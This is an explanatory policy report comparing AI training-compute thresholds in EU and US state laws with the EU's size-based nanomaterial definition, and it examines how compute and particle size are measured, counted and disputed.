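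The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 would have to send the state incident reports but would face no such fine for failing to do so. This fits the legislators' stated aim of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". California's compute threshold therefore has rather little effect by itself, and most of the law's effect depends on the revenue threshold.

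Between the two bills, California moved from controlling what developers build to requiring them to disclose their practices. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's review of the three state laws, John Bailey approves of the disclosure approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

### New York and Illinois

New York started with a bill closer to SB 1047. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from them, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer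 uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

A distilled model can inherit much of a large model's ability while using far fewer operations, and the distillation clause was meant to close that gap. But Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers as a condition of signing, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the amended version to 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the distillation clause and uses California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue threshold. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement will now start in January 2027.

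The New York law doesn't cover businesses that only use a frontier model or build a product on one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains to clients. An accounting firm that runs its software on another company's model, for example, doesn't have to count training compute.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a first among the states. SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement two years earlier. The Illinois entries in the table below are based on an earlier text, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence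 Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state | no | yes | yes |
| Independent audit of large developers | no | no | yearly, from 2028 |

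Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because a developer of advanced models will offer them in all three states. None of the three laws applies only to companies based in its own state.

The number that Biden had introduced as a stopgap thus became the American norm after his order was gone. By 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, "only a handful" of models were above 10^26, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A Trump administration order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without naming a figure, leaving the director of the National Security Agency to set one.

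### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler and Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Much of their case is about what a regulator can find out and when.

A large training run can tie up tens of thousands of chips, so a company plans it and knows before starting roughly how many operations it will take. Knowing this early matters because some precautions are useless if they come late. A thief can copy a model's weights during training, so a rule that applied only after someone had tested the finished model would leave the weights unprotected until then.

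Operations are also easy to count compared with the alternatives, although the details of what to include are contested. The total is a single number that means the same thing on different hardware. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could check a developer's figure against the bill without seeing its code or data. By contrast, there is no standard set of tests for what a model can do, two evaluators can reach different conclusions, and a developer that knows which test decides whether the law applies can train the model to do badly on it. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also far harder than showing that it has one.

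Pistillo and colleagues also argue that new abilities can appear suddenly as training compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. If abilities can arrive like this, the largest runs deserve scrutiny simply because nobody has seen a model of that size before. Other researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this may be true but think it often doesn't matter, because in many tasks only a fully correct answer is useful. Someone worried about a model designing a weapon would likewise care whether the weapon works.

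Mistakes also matter less if the threshold is only a filter, which is how both papers treat it. Heim and Koessler point out that Europe already regulates online platforms this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it creates, but reaching that number doesn't in itself make it harmful.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, published the main critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. Cohere published a condensed version for policymakers the same month. Cohere sells language models, so it had a commercial interest in where the thresholds were set.

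Hooker first questions the link between compute and capability. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a system to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Cleaner data, better designs and further work after the main training can all improve a model without a larger training run. Cohere lists recent small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

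These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they rank models by parameters. Training a small model on an enormous amount of text can take as many operations as training a larger one on less. The comparisons do show that the capability gained from a given amount of resources keeps changing, which Heim and Koessler don't dispute. They expected the change to be gradual and wanted regulators to update the threshold as it happened.

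Critics also question the link between capability and risk. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, even though a refrigerator and a dangling live wire may carry the same wattage. A model that searches a historical archive is less worrying than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Harmful training data can also cause problems in a model of any size.

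Heim and Koessler have a good answer to this. They write that "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". Rules about medical uses should cover the hospital model. Compute thresholds are for harms that a very capable model might cause almost wherever people use it, such as by helping with a cyberattack. They also accuse Hooker of misdescribing the laws she criticises.

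Heim and Koessler are less convincing about evasion. Cohere warns that a developer could hold its training compute just below the threshold and make up the difference with better methods. The developer could also keep the share of biological data low to avoid Biden's stricter threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that a company can't cut compute without making its model worse. That is true if its methods stay the same, but Cohere's point is that companies can change them. Heim and Koessler class efficiency improvements as natural progress, which may fairly describe most companies' motives, but a regulator would miss the model whatever the motive.

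Cohere also complains in its summary that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, so they would do nothing about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This was true of the American threshold but not the European one, which at least one model had already passed. In the body of the briefing, Cohere more carefully refers to "few" models and concedes that a threshold no model meets is sensible if the aim is to prepare for future risks. Biden's order did have that aim, since it called for companies to report what they were planning. A threshold above every existing model gave the government time to prepare before the first company crossed it.

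How much a crude filter burdens companies is still disputed. Heim and Koessler think the burden is small if the duties are light. Cohere objects that a safety team's attention is scarce, and that legal duties triggered by an arbitrary number leave less of it for problems people already have. Neither side offers figures. Cohere's objection applies only weakly to the California law, which requires little of small companies, but it would have applied much more strongly to SB 1047.

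### The same argument as in 2011

Hooker's argument is similar to Andrew Maynard's argument against defining nanomaterials. Heim and Koessler respond much as Hermann Stamm did, that the law needs a cutoff people can apply before the evidence is complete.

Officials favored practicality in both cases. The Commission defended its numbers as workable, without claiming that science had produced them. AI lawmakers have been less explicit, but SB 53 shows similar priorities. It requires a yearly review of its definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The review is also meant to keep the definitions in step with the science. These criteria don't explain why the number should be 10^26 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25.

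The nanomaterial officials at least had a reasoned alternative to consider, their scientific committee's figure of 0.15 percent. The AI lawmakers seem to have had no comparable figure. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for AI researchers to agree on advice to governments, and proposed that NeurIPS, their largest conference, set one up.

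Unlike the 100 nm limit, the AI compute thresholds depend on their date. A 90 nm grain is as small today as it was in 2011, but the compute thresholds were meaningful relative to the models of 2023. Europe set its threshold just below GPT-4's training compute and the United States set its threshold just above, and GPT-4 has long since stopped being a frontier model.

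## How do you measure whether a material is a nanomaterial?

A grain that was 90 nm wide in 2011 is still 90 nm wide, but two laboratories may get different results when they measure it. When the European Commission set its size limit, it admitted that particles are often hard to measure. The EU later funded a research project called NanoDefine to find out which instruments could measure them. *Guidance on the implementation of the Commission Recommendation 2022/C 229/01* (Rauscher, Kestens and colleagues, 2023), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to apply the current definition.

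In most cases the laboratory has to check whether the median of the particles' smallest widths is above 100 nm. A technician separates the particles, photographs them, decides which shapes in the picture count as particles, measures each one and works out the median, and each of these steps can change the answer.

### Separating and photographing the particles

Fine powders clump, so the technician first stirs the powder into a liquid and breaks up the clumps with ultrasound. For example, in *Counting Small Particles in Electron Microscopy Images*, Bresch, Hodoroaba and colleagues (2022) put 0.16 milligrams of zinc oxide into a millilitre of ethanol, applied ultrasound for 15 minutes, and placed less than a hundredth of a millilitre of the mixture on a fine copper mesh.

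The additive that keeps the particles apart can matter more than the ultrasound. Babick, Mielke and colleagues (2016), in *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?*, tried two additives on the same barium sulfate powder. With one, a short burst of ultrasound broke up the clumps about as far as they would go, but with the other, even a long treatment left more coarse material. Drying also forms new clumps, because particles collect at the edge of a drying drop. Nobody can tell these from the earlier clumps in the final image.

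The technician then uses an electron microscope, since visible light has too long a wavelength to show objects this small clearly. The technician outlines each particle and measures its minimum Feret diameter, which is the smallest gap between two parallel lines that just enclose the outline, like the jaws of a calliper. Since one nanoscale dimension is enough, Rauscher and colleagues say a technician who finds any width below 100 nm needn't look for the smallest.

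### What counts as one particle

Many particles remain in clusters even after ultrasound. Bresch and colleagues counted the particles in one image of zinc oxide under four common rules. The table gives their results for each particle's smallest width and for the diameter of a circle with the same area as the particle's outline, another common measure of size.

| What counts as one particle | Particles counted | Median smallest width | Median equal-area diameter |
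|---|---|---|---|
| Each separate particle, ignoring clusters | 2 | 43 nm | 52 nm |
| Each separate particle and each whole cluster | 7 | 98 nm | 126 nm |
| Each particle in a loose cluster, but each fused cluster as a whole | 41 | 85 nm | 106 nm |
| Each particle in every cluster | 104 | 58 nm | 78 nm |

EU law requires counting by the last of these rules. Measured by equal-area diameter, this powder is a nanomaterial under that rule, but not if the laboratory counts each fused cluster as one particle, as two international microscopy standards do. In 2022, no standard existed for counting particles the way the EU requires.

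The choice of rule can still matter when objects are measured by their smallest width, which better fits the EU definition. All four medians are then below 100 nm, but the 98 nm figure comes from a curve that the team fitted to just seven objects. Five of those were clusters more than 100 nm across, so the middle object in a plain count is above 100 nm, and counting whole clusters would have taken this powder out of the definition.

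The team chose the zinc oxide image because small changes in the rule greatly affect its results. In an image of titanium dioxide, the count ranged from 16 to 116 particles, but the typical size was above 100 nm under every rule.

Even with the rule settled, people outline particles differently. Bresch and colleagues drew their outlines with a computer mouse and estimated that the number of particles counted under the EU rule could vary by 10 to 20 percent. They knew of no validated software for counting clustered particles. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on technical requirements for regulated food and feed product applications* also warns that manual measurement is slow and prone to operator bias.

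Within a cluster, the EU rule applies only to particles that someone can identify. If the particles have fused with no visible boundaries, the laboratory measures the whole cluster. The result can therefore depend on the microscope. Some tabletop instruments can barely detect anything smaller than 100 nm. Bresch and colleagues photographed the same two zinc oxide clusters with one microscope in two modes, and the smaller particles inside them were clearly visible in only one mode.

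A company that wants a larger median could thus benefit from a lower-quality image. The European Commission wrote in its 2022 review that the word "identifiable" is no reason to skip proper measurement. Rauscher and colleagues want laboratories to report in detail how they identified the particles, so that a regulator can check their work.

Under American chemicals rules, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency counts each cluster as one particle and exempts substances with less than 1 percent of their weight in nanoscale particles, according to *Nanomaterials within an Advanced Materials Framework* (Rauscher, Rasmussen and Garmendia Aguirre, 2024). The 2,000 nm clusters of 40 nm grains that count as a nanomaterial in Europe would therefore be exempt from the American rule.

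### From a count to a median

The laboratory now sorts the particles by width, which gives the number-based size distribution, and finds the median, the width with as many particles below it as above. This doesn't require a huge number of particles. When Babick and colleagues recalculated medians from random subsets of their images, 200 particles were enough to come within 2 percent of the result for the largest sample.

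However, counting more particles doesn't correct for those missing from the image. Small particles stick to large ones or lie hidden beneath them, so the measured median comes out too high. The problem is worst in powders with a wide range of particle sizes, where a tiny weight of fine particles can determine the result.

Suppose a powder is 99 percent by weight spheres 500 nm across and 1 percent spheres 50 nm across, all of the same substance. A 500 nm sphere is ten times as wide as a 50 nm one, so it weighs 1,000 times as much. There are therefore 1,000 small spheres for every 99 large ones, and the small spheres make up 91 percent of the particles. The powder is a nanomaterial by a wide margin, although nearly all its weight is in particles five times the size limit.

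The powder would still be a nanomaterial if the small spheres made up only about 0.1 percent of its weight, since there would then be one small sphere for each large one. A method that weighs the particles would have to be accurate to within a fraction of 0.1 percent to classify such a powder correctly. Brown, Boyko and colleagues (2013) write more generally, in *Toward Advancing Nano-Object Count Metrology*, that a difference of 1 percent by volume can become a difference of more than 50 percent by number.

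### What light scattering and centrifuges miss

Microscopy can take a few hours per sample, whereas dynamic light scattering takes less than an hour. A technician shines a laser through particles suspended in liquid. Small particles move faster than large ones, so the light they scatter flickers faster, and software calculates a diameter from the rate of flicker.

That diameter is the diameter of whatever is moving, which may be a whole cluster of particles. Light from large particles also masks light from small ones, because at these sizes the amount scattered rises roughly with the square of a particle's volume. A 100 nm particle scatters about 1,300 times as much light as a 30 nm one. Babick and colleagues tested a silica mixture in which 61 percent of the particles were nanoscale by scanning electron microscopy, and light scattering missed the finest group completely.

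Centrifuges sort particles by how fast they settle. *Validity range of centrifuges for the regulation of nanomaterials* describes a measurement on around 100 billion particles, far more than anyone could photograph. But the standard methods that don't use images give results by weight or volume, which software must convert into counts. It does this by dividing by the cube of the diameter, so a little noise at the small end of the scale can add a great many nonexistent particles to the count.

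Different instruments give quite similar sizes for simple materials. Rauscher and colleagues list certified sizes of about 81 to 93 nm for a reference sample of silica particles measured by light scattering, centrifuges, X-rays and electron microscopy. Measurements of commercial powders seldom agree this closely.

### Estimating size from surface area

A technician can estimate particle size from surface area, without photographing or separating the particles. The technician dries the powder, exposes it to a gas, usually nitrogen, and measures how much gas sticks to it. That gives the surface area per gram, and multiplying by the density of the solid gives the volume-specific surface area (VSSA).

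A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6, so its VSSA is 6/*d*, the same as for a cube of side *d*. If *d* is in thousandths of a millimetre, the VSSA is in square metres per cubic centimetre. It is 6/0.1, or 60, for spheres of 100 nm and 6/1, or 6, for spheres of 1,000 nm.

The EU's 2011 recommendation used a VSSA of 60 in its alternative test for a nanomaterial. The 2022 version dropped that test and instead excludes any material with a VSSA below 6.

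The conversion depends on particle shape. VSSA is about 4 divided by the thickness for long fibres, and about 2 divided by the thickness for flat plates. Wohlleben, Mielke and colleagues (2017), in *Reliable nanomaterial classification of powders using the volume-specific surface area method*, measured a VSSA of 41.9 for kaolin, a clay made of tiny plates. This implies a diameter of 143 nm if the particles are treated as spheres, but a thickness of 48 nm if they are treated as plates.

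Ordinary electron microscopy gave a median of about 124 nm for the same kaolin clay, because the plates lie flat and the images show their width. Images of plates in random positions, some on edge, gave a thickness of about 37 nm. Kaolin is therefore a nanomaterial that the usual reference method would miss.

Pores cause the opposite error, because gas also sticks to their inner walls. Wohlleben and colleagues tested a zeolite, a mineral full of microscopic channels, whose VSSA was 803. Solid spheres with that VSSA would be about 7 nm in diameter, but the median under the microscope was 118 nm. More detailed gas measurements can separate the pores from the outer surface, though the two versions the team tried disagreed on some materials.

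Surface area is also an average over the whole powder, so it doesn't show how many small particles there are. The mixture of 500 nm and 50 nm spheres has a VSSA of about 13, the same as uniform spheres of 459 nm. Wohlleben and colleagues found the same problem in a real mixture. They added 10 percent by weight of ultrafine barium sulfate to a coarser grade, so that fine particles outnumbered coarse ones by 300 to 1. The VSSA implied a diameter of 258 nm, so the mixture would have counted as an ordinary material.

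The EU's exclusion limit of 6 avoids that mistake, since the barium sulfate mixture had a VSSA of 23, but it can still lead to others of the same kind. A powder with ten 50 nm spheres for every 1,100 nm sphere is 91 percent nanoscale by number, but its VSSA is about 5.6, so the 2022 text excludes it.

Rauscher and colleagues acknowledge that adding an equal or slightly larger number of small particles would hardly change the VSSA of such a coarse powder. Oddly, they give this as a reason why the limit is appropriate. It makes more sense as a decision that a trace of fine dust shouldn't make a coarse powder a nanomaterial, even if the dust particles outnumber the coarse ones. In this example, the small spheres make up less than 0.1% of the weight.

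### How well the methods agree

Babick and colleagues carried out the main NanoDefine comparison. Nine participants used 14 techniques on 15 materials and completed 174 successful analyses. Six of the materials were simple test particles, mostly spheres, and nine were commercial powders, including pigments, fillers and kaolin. Participants followed the same instructions for preparing samples and used the instruments' usual software, so that the results would reflect ordinary practice.

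Different methods gave very different sizes for the same ultrafine barium sulfate powder. Its median particle size was about 30 nm by electron microscopy, 75 nm by light scattering and 200 nm by particle tracking, which follows individual particles as they move in a liquid. X-ray scattering even put two grades of barium sulfate in the wrong order, giving 103 nm for the ultrafine grade and 54 nm for the coarser one.

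The team used a scanning electron microscope as the reference because it was the only microscope that measured every material. Two other electron microscopes gave results within 20 percent of the reference for eight of the 15 materials, and differed by up to a factor of two for the rest. Light scattering, centrifuges and one aerosol method are quicker, and their results were mostly within a factor of 2.5 of the reference. A median above 250 nm from one of these quicker methods therefore suggests that a material is not a nanomaterial, a median below 40 nm strongly suggests that it is, and a material with a median in between needs another test.

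Babick and colleagues don't give an overall error rate, but they report "very few" wrong classifications in either direction for materials with medians outside the range from 50 to 150 nm. Within that range, they expect even electron microscopy laboratories to disagree. The results are encouraging for most powders, but the test was fairly easy because most of the materials were far from the limit. It also measured agreement with electron microscopy, which gave the wrong result for kaolin.

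Wohlleben and colleagues tested their surface-area method, which sends doubtful materials for a second test, on 25 materials. It classified 15 as nanomaterials and three as ordinary, and left seven undecided. It produced no false negatives and two false positives, both porous materials. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the team had set its margins using some of the same materials. The error count is also low partly because the method left more than a quarter of the materials undecided.

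NanoDefine also produced a free program, the NanoDefiner e-tool, which recommends tests and leads the user through the classification. Brüngel and colleagues (2023), in *NanoDefiner Framework and e-Tool Revisited According to the European Commission’s Nanomaterial Definition*, updated it for the 2022 definition and checked it on five materials.

| Material | VSSA (m²/cm³) | Further test and median | Nanomaterial? |
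|---|---|---|---|
| Methacrylate polymer | 1 | none needed | no |
| Ultrafine barium sulfate | 149 | light scattering, 76 nm | yes |
| Yellow pigment | 93 | electron microscopy, 39 nm | yes |
| Fine calcium carbonate | 15 | electron microscopy, 153 nm | no |
| Carbon nanotubes | 480 | electron microscopy, 12 nm | yes |

All five classifications were the same as under the 2011 definition. But the team picked the materials to test every branch of the decision process and reused measurements from the earlier project. The results show that the program follows the rules, but they can't show how often a company using it would get a wrong answer. None of the medians in the table is between 80 and 150 nm, where mistakes are most likely.

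### Borderline powders and who pays for the doubt

It is usually easier to show that a powder is a nanomaterial than to show that it isn't. As Rauscher and colleagues explain, a laboratory can never completely rule out having missed a large number of very small particles. Under the updated NanoDefiner procedure, a material is a nanomaterial if a suitable quick method gives a median of 100 nm or less. A higher median is inconclusive, because these methods tend to overestimate size. Only a VSSA below 6 or a confirmatory test, normally electron microscopy, can show that the material is not a nanomaterial.

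Rauscher and colleagues say that high-resolution imaging is the only reliable option for heavily clustered industrial powders. For irregularly shaped particles, they recommend measuring both the smallest width and the largest circle that fits inside the outline, because the smallest width can be misleading when a particle is shaped like a boomerang or a star.

Borderline cases remain because the definition has no margin around 100 nm. A powder with a median particle size of 98 nm is a nanomaterial and one with a median of 102 nm is not, yet measurements from two good microscopes can easily differ by more than 4 nm. Babick and colleagues sensibly suggest weighing the evidence from several methods in such cases, but this requires the judgement that a numerical limit was supposed to replace.

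The studies compare costs without giving prices. Wohlleben and colleagues describe gas adsorption as cheap, and many manufacturers already use it for quality control. Electron microscopy takes more time and skill. A company registering a nanomaterial under REACH often has to pay for microscopy anyway, because it must report details such as particle shape. Classification therefore adds the most cost for a company whose powder has a VSSA of 6 or more but turns out not to be a nanomaterial.

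On paper, any doubt counts against the company, which has to do the testing and isn't excused from doing more by a quick result above 100 nm. Wohlleben, who works for the chemical company BASF, and colleagues point out that a false positive costs the producer money and puts it at a disadvantage, while for consumers it only means a more thorough safety check. A false negative saves the producer money, but the material may go without nano-specific checks it should have had.

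The final microscope test protects the public less than these rules suggest. Clusters that haven't been broken up, hidden small particles and plates lying flat all make a powder look coarser than it is, so the most common errors bias the result towards "not a nanomaterial". The NanoDefiner program doesn't catch these errors, because it accepts whatever measurements the user enters and leaves the user responsible for their accuracy.

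In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre's *Two certified reference materials for more reliable nanomaterial testing* (2025) announced titanium dioxide and barium sulfate powders that laboratories can use to check their test methods. The announcement came nearly fourteen years after the Commission adopted a definition of nanomaterials that depends on measuring such powders correctly.

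## How do you measure the compute that trained a model?

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer's chips performed over the weeks or months of training. A laboratory can measure a powder years after a factory made it, but a finished model contains no record of its training compute, so the developer has to calculate it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two standard methods. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

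### Two ways to do the arithmetic

One method counts operations from the design of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. The total is therefore about

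*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. *Estimation*, part of the documentation from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains that *P* is the number of active parameters for these models. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 200 billion of them for each token, *P* is 200 billion. *D* counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion.

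The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. A model less than a sixth of that size took more, 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

The other method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is each chip's top speed, and *U* is the share of that speed they achieved on average. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI gives a typical *U* of 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 70 days to perform the 2.4 × 10^25 operations in the example above.

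Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the design when it can, because outsiders usually have to guess *U*. The Commission guessed 50 percent for a model whose developer had reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 30 percent, the same chip-hours would give about 4 × 10^23.

Precision also causes confusion, because chips can work with shorter, less exact numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic has the same total but needs about half the chip time. An outsider who knows the chip-hours but not the precision can easily get the total wrong by a factor of two. SB 53 doesn't mention precision, but it counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid its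 threshold by training with whole numbers. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations.

### What goes into the total

A developer can do this arithmetic in minutes. Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder, because developers now use many steps beyond a single training run. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 percent of the total, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. How a company counted the rest hardly mattered then, but it may matter now.

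The Commission's general rule is that a company should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The California Legislature addressed the question in one sentence of SB 53, under which the total includes compute for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes the developer makes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

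| Compute used for | Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Exploratory runs and failed experiments | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic training data | counts, unless the data is public | not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Training models later merged into this one | counts | not mentioned |
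| Training separate models that score answers | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | doesn't count | not mentioned |

Under the guidelines, a company can leave out compute that contributed to the final model only through what its staff learned. If it trains ten small models to find the best training method and then trains one large model, only the large model's compute counts. But if it starts the final run from the weights of an earlier model, it must include the operations that produced those weights. SB 53's phrase "the original training run" suggests that California's law also excludes experiments, though the law is not explicit.

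**Synthetic data** is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for generating all 100 included. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. So if the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on 10 of them. Epoch AI estimates that generating data accounted for about 25 percent of the pre-training compute of Microsoft's phi-4, and calls this relatively extreme.

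The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because people may be unable to tell that data from other public text. A developer just above the threshold could therefore publish its synthetic data and leave the compute that generated it out of the total. In California, companies could reasonably disagree about whether "the original training run" includes data generation.

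Developers can distil a large model, the "teacher", into a smaller one, the "student". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability while using 3 percent of the compute. Under the guidelines, a company counts the compute used to train the student and to generate any private data the teacher produced for it, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

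If a company merges two models by averaging their weights, and each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the result has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses the EU threshold. If it instead uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student to imitate a teacher that took 10^26, the student stays below the threshold because the teacher's training isn't counted. Yet the student may well be more capable than the merged model. Excluding the teacher's training does have a practical advantage, because counting it would put every student of a very large model above the threshold, however weak the student was.

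The European Commission also uses a lower training-compute threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, which determines whether its developer must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The threshold is more than 10^23 operations, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. It is only an indicator, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities can be.

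The Commission's draft used 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number after concluding that some of the models behind it were academic research projects and shouldn't have influenced it. SB 53 has no such lower number and describes a foundation model only in words.

The same model can have two correct compute totals, because a company counts differently for each of the two European thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it also counts any other operations that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as those used to generate private synthetic data.

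**Room for error.** The Commission accepts any method that, in the company's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. For the worked example of 2.4 × 10^25, the whole range, about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But a company that estimates 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, may be using up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it. The company should make this estimate before the main training run starts. If the result is below the threshold, it must keep tracking its compute in case the total rises. SB 53 has no stated margin of error.

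### When another company modifies the model

Developers often keep training a model after they release it. The Commission treats this later training as work on the same model, so the original developer adds those operations to its total. California does much the same.

A company that fine-tunes another company's released model can take on a developer's duties. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the model in the worked example, a third would be 8 × 10^24 operations. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to as well, and the company that modified it takes on the corresponding duties.

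The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed amount of compute would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission says that few modifications meet the threshold yet and that the rule is mainly for the future.

A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute went into it. If it can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. In the worked example, a company that couldn't find out the original total would reach the limit with less than half the compute it would otherwise take. This gives the company a good reason to ask the original developer for the total, though the developer has no similar reason to provide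 it.

SB 53 has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model counts only its own operations, and becomes a frontier developer only if those exceed 10^26. The modified model may be a frontier model even if the start-up isn't a frontier developer, because the model's total includes the original training run. The vetoed SB 1047 had a much lower threshold for companies that fine-tuned large models.

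### Who can check the figure

In Europe, a developer that crosses 10^25 must send the Commission its total to two significant figures and describe how it calculated the figure. California's SB 53 requires neither, even in the report that a frontier developer must publish with each model. It also doesn't require a developer that believes it is below 10^26 to explain its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer is really below the threshold or has counted wrongly.

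Checking the figure against a cloud company's records, as Heim and Koessler suggested, would work well for catching very large errors. But a bill for chip-hours doesn't show how many hours went into the final model and how many into experiments, and only some of those hours count under the European rules. A developer that runs its own data centre has no cloud bill to check.

Researchers outside the companies therefore estimate the training compute. Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how far off it may be, and gives each label a 90 percent confidence interval.

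| Label | Margin | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | the developer reported the total, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | some important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | the estimate rests on plausible ranges for unreported details |

These margins are very wide compared with the factor of 10 between the legal thresholds. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because it had to work from second-hand reports of the chips and training time. If the central estimate is 2 × 10^25, the interval runs from about 6 × 10^23, well below the EU threshold, to 6 × 10^26, well above California's. Even a "confident" estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 would only place a model between 8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^25, which isn't enough to show that it crossed the EU threshold.

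Estimates can also differ from legal totals because the counting rules differ. Epoch AI leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Commission includes it when the data is private. An estimate that is correct under Epoch AI's rules could therefore be too low under the AI Act.

When developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It takes models whose training compute is known, plots their scores against that compute, and reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. This works only if the model in question was trained about as efficiently as the others. If it was trained more efficiently, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using comparison models of similar efficiency, but developers don't disclose how efficient their training is.

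### How the estimates for Claude turned out

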